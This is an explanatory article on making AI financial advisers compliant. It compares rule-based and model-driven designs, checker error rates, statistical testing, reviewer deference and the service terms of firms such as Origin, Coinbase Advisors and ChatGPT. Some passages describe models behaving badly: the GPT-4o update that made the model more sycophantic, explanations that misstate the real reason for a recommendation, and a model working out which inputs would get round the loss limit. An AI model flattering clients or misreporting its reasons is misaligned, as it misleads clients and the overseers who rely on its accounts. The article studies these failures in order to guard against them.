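To avoid owing the 61-year-old $44,100, a firm has to stop its assistant from recommending the 90% portfolio. It also needs evidence, before any client complains, that such recommendations rarely reach clients. The strength of the evidence it can produce depends mostly on which part of the system decides what to recommend.

### Four designs

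| Design | What the firm can prove | What it has to estimate or take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends freely | How often a sample of test conversations went wrong | How the model behaves in every other conversation |
| The model talks and fixed rules decide | Which portfolio each recorded client profile leads to | Whether the model recorded the facts correctly and explained the result accurately |
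| The model recommends and a second system checks | That no recommendation broke a fixed rule in the checker | How many bad recommendations break no written rule |
| The model drafts and a human adviser decides | That a qualified person approved each recommendation | How carefully that person read it |

A model that recommends freely can respond to anything a client mentions, but the firm can only sample what it does. Instructions don't change this. Beth Haddock, the chief legal officer of the software firm AdvisorEngine, suggests that advisers begin every query by telling the model that they are fiduciaries, and expects this to take out hallucinations, according to Financial Planning's *How getting AI to 'think' like an advisor can lighten regulatory risks*. That seems optimistic, since a similar instruction made little difference in the Bakshi audit. Haddock's other advice is better: ask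 the tool's maker for a paper on its methodology, and document the inquiry in case a regulator asks. (Haddock concedes that AI companies aren't always forthcoming.)

If fixed rules choose the portfolio, the firm can check those rules in advance, as it could with a robo-adviser. Two clients with the same recorded facts will get the same portfolio, even if the model talks to them differently.

A checker can be a list of fixed rules or another language model. Fixed rules can block every portfolio that would take this client below $140,000 after a 35% fall, but they won't catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. A second model might, and the firm has to measure how often it does. If the first model gives unsuitable advice in 1% of conversations and the checker catches 90% of those cases, the client still gets unsuitable advice in one conversation in 1,000. If the two models learned from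 much the same text, they may miss the same errors, and a checker that catches only half of them raises that rate to one in 200.

False alarms are a problem too. Over 10,000 conversations, the better checker would block 90 of the 100 bad recommendations. If it also blocked 2% of the 9,900 good ones, it would raise 198 false alarms, more than two-thirds of all its alarms. Staff who handle them would soon expect each alarm to be false.

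Origin, an American money-management service, combines several of these ideas. Its *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* describes language models that interpret the client's question, conventional software that does the arithmetic, and 138 automated checks on each answer, including one for suitability. Other models do some of the checking. The language models still appear to choose what to recommend. Origin publishes its scores on mock exams for financial planners, but exam questions supply the client's facts, which a real adviser has to find out. Better evidence of compliance would be how many unsuitable recommendations the checks catch or miss, which Origin doesn't publish.

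Fortune (2026) reports that Astor, a start-up, uses its own AI agents to fact-check its advice. Fact-checking should catch an invented savings account, but it won't catch a recommendation of a real fund that is unsuitable for the client.

### One request, with fixed rules deciding

The 61-year-old again asks for aggressive growth. In a system where the model talks and fixed rules decide, the request might go through these steps:

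1. The model interviews the client and fills in a form. Each entry includes the client's own words and a mark showing whether the client stated the fact or the model inferred it.
2. Software checks the form. A blank in a required field, or a conflict such as "aggressive growth" alongside a $140,000 minimum, makes the model ask another question.
3. The client sees the completed form and corrects any mistakes.
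4. The rules set aside $60,000 in cash, which leaves $180,000. The client can afford to lose $40,000, and the firm's investment committee has chosen to plan for a 35% fall, so the limit on shares is about $114,000. The firm offers portfolios with 25%, 50% or 75% in shares. The boldest would put $135,000 in shares, so the rules choose the middle one, with $90,000.
5. The rules return the portfolio together with the reasons for it, such as the cash need and the loss limit.
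6. The model writes an explanation. Software blocks the message if it contains a figure or a product that the rules didn't supply.
7. The system stores the conversation, the form, the message, and the versions of the model and the rules.

The mark in the first step matters because models infer a lot. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises firms to be cautious with systems that infer preferences from behaviour, and to test whether the inferences match clients' actual goals.

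Errors can still enter, most easily at the first step. If the model records a $60,000 cash need as $6,000, correctly applying the rules leads to setting aside too little cash and choosing the riskiest portfolio, with $175,500 in shares. After shares fall 35% and the client spends the $60,000, $118,575 is left, which is $21,425 below the minimum. Showing the client the form should catch many such mistakes, but people often approve forms without reading them.

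The form may have no field for some relevant facts, so if a client mentions a parent's care-home fees, the model may reply with sympathy but record nothing. The firm could add a field for any other relevant information and send the case to a person whenever the model fills it in.

The rules can also be wrong, and planning for a 35% fall for every client is debatable. But anyone at the firm can read that rule, argue with it and change it for all clients at once.

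The explanation may also differ from the actual decision. The model might write that the portfolio "keeps you above $140,000", although the rules tested only a 35% fall. The software would let this through because the figure is correct. Or the model might write that the portfolio was chosen because the client is cautious, when the client asked for aggressive growth and the loss limit ruled it out. It would be safer for the firm to write the reason and the main risk itself, and let the model answer questions about them.

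A disappointed client might then ask what they would have to enter to get the 75% portfolio. A helpful model could calculate that lowering the minimum to $132,750 would be enough. If the client changes an answer just after a refusal, the system should treat the change as a contradiction to resolve and keep both versions of the answer.

This design gives up some of the model's judgement, but clients may lose little as a result. In the simulation of Chinese fund investors, those who followed personalised fixed rules did about as well as those advised by the best language models.

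The stored conversation is the firm's main evidence of compliance, whether or not the law requires the firm to keep it. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether a prompt counts as a business record, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026). A prompt could be treated like an internet search, which brokers haven't had to keep, or like a message to a colleague, which they have. Saurack suggests that firms save AI interactions by default when they are tied to customer information.

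### Testing the system

The firm can test fixed rules exhaustively, or at least at every point where the answer changes. The conversation around them needs different methods.

One way to test whether the adviser records a client's facts correctly is to have another language model play the client, working from a fact sheet the adviser can't see. At the end of the interview, software compares the form the adviser filled in with the sheet. Nobody has to grade the result, so a firm can run thousands of interviews overnight. The simulated clients should be difficult to interview, for example by giving monthly figures when asked for yearly ones, forgetting a debt until late in the conversation, and contradicting themselves. Transcripts of real interviews are the best source of such behaviour. The firm should also hire some people to play clients, in case the simulated ones are too articulate.

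The firm has to run each test case many times. Origin's *AI Advisor Disclaimers and Limitations* warns users that its models can give different, "though compliant", answers to the same question. If a case fails in one run out of 20 on average, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, and even 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time.

A firm can test the adviser with pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. Removing the $60,000 cash need should raise the amount in shares, but changing the client's sex should not affect it. The test for sycophancy also uses paired cases, which differ only in the client's opinions.

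Experts still have to judge whether free text would mislead a client, or whether an unusual recommendation has a reasonable basis. Two qualified advisers should grade each conversation without seeing the other's verdict or knowing which version of the system produced it. Their rate of agreement can be deceptive. If each passes 95% of conversations, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

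κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the advisers agree on 93% of conversations, κ is only about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They probably have different ideas of what suitable means, and the firm should settle that before it counts failures.

Suitability also needs its own pass-or-fail grade, because clear writing can offset a serious mistake in a score that combines quality and accuracy, like the one OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's finance feature.

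### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose the experts find no unsuitable recommendation in 300 conversations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact 95% upper bound, which the 3/*n* rule approximates:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a firm tests 300 conversations and finds no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a result with no failures would have been less than 5% likely. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 conversations are too few to show it.

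| Clean, independent conversations | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. A firm that fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 conversations until they all pass has adjusted the system to fit the test, so it needs to test the system on new conversations before it can claim 1% again.

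Real test cases are seldom independent. A firm will typically write a few dozen client profiles and run each one several times, and runs of the same profile tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of runs per profile and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With 30 profiles, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 conversations are worth about 55. The upper bound rises to just over 5%, which allows more than 50,000 failures in a million.

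A firm can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every run has the same result. It could estimate ρ from a result that varies, such as the recommended share in stocks, or it could assume the worst case and count only the 30 profiles, which gives a bound of nearly 10%. Even the profiles may not be independent if the same employee wrote them all and overlooked, for example, clients who are selling a house.

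A firm that tests its adviser only on fluent people who know what they earn will learn little about how it handles people who aren't fluent or don't know their income, even if it runs many more tests without a failure. Failures among real clients will also tend to cluster, because a new tax rate or a market crash affects many of them in the same week.

Expert grading soon takes too long as the number of conversations grows. At 20 minutes each, 300 conversations take 100 hours and 30,000 take 10,000 hours. This is a practical reason to let fixed rules decide. Software can compare 30,000 completed forms with their fact sheets, and the experts can focus on the rules and a sample of explanations.

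### Testing again after an update

A firm should keep clients on the version of the model that it tested. But developers retire old versions, so the firm will eventually have to switch. Before it does, it should run the same cases on both versions and review those whose results changed.

Suppose that 12 of 1,000 cases go from pass to fail and 3 go from fail to pass. The overall pass rate has dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur less than 4% of the time. The firm should read the 12 new failures before switching, especially if they have something in common, such as clients close to retirement.

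An upgrade to an underlying model may not improve the system built on it, though Origin assumes it always will. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was meant as an upgrade, but it made the model more sycophantic.

A firm needs to keep testing its AI adviser after launch by monitoring it. The AI principles of LPL Financial, a large American broker and adviser, call for monitoring that can detect when a system's performance drifts from expectations, with numerical thresholds where appropriate. For example, a firm could investigate whenever the average stock allocation for clients over 60 moved by more than five percentage points in a month.

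### What human review adds

A human adviser who reviews the model's draft can notice things that no rule covers, such as a client who sounds frightened or a plan that meets every limit but is unwise for someone about to divorce. But the adviser can only judge what they see. If the model's summary leaves out the $60,000, an adviser who reads only the summary may approve the 90% portfolio in good faith.

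Reviewers also defer to AI, though the best evidence comes from outside finance. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

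Those radiologists followed bad suggestions, but people also miss problems that a computer doesn't flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring simulated flight instruments alone responded to 97% of events. Those with a computer aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. A financial adviser could similarly miss a client's need for cash when checking a draft that omits it. Advisers may do better than the participants because they often know the client, or worse because they have other clients waiting.

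Careful review is expensive. At ten minutes per recommendation, reviewing a million recommendations would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 full-time reviewers working for a year. If their time cost $100 an hour, each review would cost about $17. Origin's 2024 price list charged $9.99 to $12.99 a month for its standard tier, so a single review would cost more than a month's fee.

Firms may also want to use the time AI saves to serve more clients. Shaw (2026) reports in *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia* that AI may let the bank's advisers triple their client loads. An adviser with three times as many clients would have a third as much time for each and would rely more on AI's drafts.

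A firm can measure deference by putting deliberately bad drafts into the reviewers' queue and stopping them before they reach a client. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though with so few drafts the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The firm can also have advisers choose a portfolio before they see the model's choice. This takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for large sums, contradictory answers and a random sample of ordinary cases, since otherwise nobody would look at the errors that the software failed to flag.

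According to Financial Planning, Haddock suggests sending AI-drafted recommendations to an investment committee and keeping the agenda and papers as proof. This works well for a handful of model portfolios, or for the rules that assign them to clients, but it wouldn't work for a separate recommendation to each of 100,000 clients.

### What firms have launched, and on what terms

Several American companies now offer AI advice as investment advisers registered with the SEC, and makers of general-purpose chatbots have added finance features without registering. The next table compares the terms of three services, using Origin's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2024), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026). Form CRS is the short summary that American advisers must give ordinary investors.

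| Service | Duty the company accepts | What it disclaims or leaves to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | To act as an investment adviser under the Advisers Act | Most liability short of gross negligence, and any above the fees paid; planning clients must report changes in their finances |
| Coinbase Advisor | To act in the client's best interest and not put its own interest ahead | Monitoring of the client's account; carrying out the trades |
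| ChatGPT | No adviser's duty | Accuracy; use in place of professional advice; most liability |

A client who had paid Origin $12.99 a month for a year could recover at most about $156 under that cap, compared with the 61-year-old's claim of $44,100. Disputes go to private arbitration in Boston, and the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees, which would deter many clients from trying. The agreement also states that clients keep any legal rights they can't waive. That may not save the cap. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC warned that a clause excusing an adviser from liability that the law doesn't let clients waive is likely to mislead ordinary clients, even if the contract preserves their rights elsewhere. (The agreement dates from January 2024, before the release of the models that Origin describes using, so Origin may have changed it since.)

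Origin's descriptions of its product are hard to reconcile. Origin's *Introducing The First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* promises that every recommendation is reviewed against fiduciary standards, and its closing disclaimer describes the service as personalised financial advice. Users must complete a suitability questionnaire before they can get this advice. Yet the help page calls all recommendations "for informational purposes only" and notes that the AI Advisor is not a licensed financial adviser. The statement about licensing is accurate for the software, but the company behind it is a registered adviser and can't disclaim its duties that way.

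Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, accepts the best-interest duty more plainly. According to DIGIT, the duty belongs to a separate company, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, which holds the registration. Coinbase Advisors periodically reviews the language model's outputs for consistency with the investment objectives "of the Program". Such a review wouldn't be enough by itself, because suitability depends on the client's objectives.

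Coinbase Advisors limits its advice to digital assets, equities and derivatives. The 61-year-old needs $60,000 in cash and a large amount in bonds, so the best advice might be to keep most of the money elsewhere. The company charges no advisory fee, but its affiliates earn revenue when clients trade and may share that revenue with it. If they already do, the word "may" raises the same problem the SEC found in the Robare Group's disclosure.

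Coinbase also promises more on its product page than in the summary. It advertises an adviser "you can trust" that can proactively alert clients to new risks, although the summary rules out monitoring their accounts. A client who has received a few alerts could reasonably believe that someone is watching the portfolio. Coinbase also warns on the product page that outputs may be inaccurate or incomplete.

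Era, a San Francisco start-up, comes closest to relying on fixed rules. Clients choose from predetermined portfolios without dealing with a human adviser. Era's chief executive accepts the same best-interest obligations as any registered adviser, according to InvestmentNews' *No advisors, no problem?* (2026). Unlike Coinbase, Era promises to monitor clients' positions, and it may recommend rebalancing. It managed no money when it registered in March 2026. Because clients pick their own portfolios, Era's compliance will depend partly on how its system responds when a client picks an unsuitable one.

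Large firms have moved more slowly. The Decoder reported that when Morgan Stanley introduced its first assistant for advisers in 2023, an executive said humans would continue to give investment advice. According to OpenAI, which helped build the assistant, nearly all of the bank's adviser teams now use such tools every day. Celent's *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management* (2025) describes another tool that writes up client meetings and drafts follow-up emails. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the partnership in September 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for financial firms, developed with Morgan Stanley.

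*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) identifies advisory work as the next use of AI agents at the big banks. In July, Morgan Stanley announced a test of assistants that talk to wealth-management clients at all hours, analyse their investments and suggest strategies. According to Saurack, the bank says that human oversight will be constant and that agents won't have autonomy over portfolio decisions. A person is unlikely to approve every overnight reply, so oversight presumably means monitoring and spot checks. Leaving the final decision to the client doesn't remove the bank's duty, because a suggested strategy can still be a recommendation. The bank doesn't seem to have published separate terms for the assistant, but as both a broker and an investment adviser, it would owe whichever duty applies to the client's account.

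Fidelity was more cautious with Freya, a tool that answers customers' questions about personal finance and tells them its responses are not advice, Fortune (2026) reports. For a broker, that disclaimer helps only if the responses are not in fact recommendations.

More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI, and subscribers in the United States can connect accounts at over 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, investments and debts but can't move money. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample plan that sets monthly limits on restaurants and shopping based on one person's salary and spending. The plan is personal advice, but it doesn't involve securities. If a user with the same accounts connected asked ChatGPT which fund to sell, that question would.

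OpenAI's terms make users responsible for deciding whether an answer is accurate and appropriate, with human review where needed. The Next Web warns that users get what feels like professional advice from a company with no legal duty to act in their best interest. OpenAI's policies also forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says developers can use such terms to shift liability to users. The ban on tailored advice is presumably aimed at people who would pass ChatGPT's answers on to others, since OpenAI invites subscribers to connect their brokerage accounts and ask ChatGPT questions.
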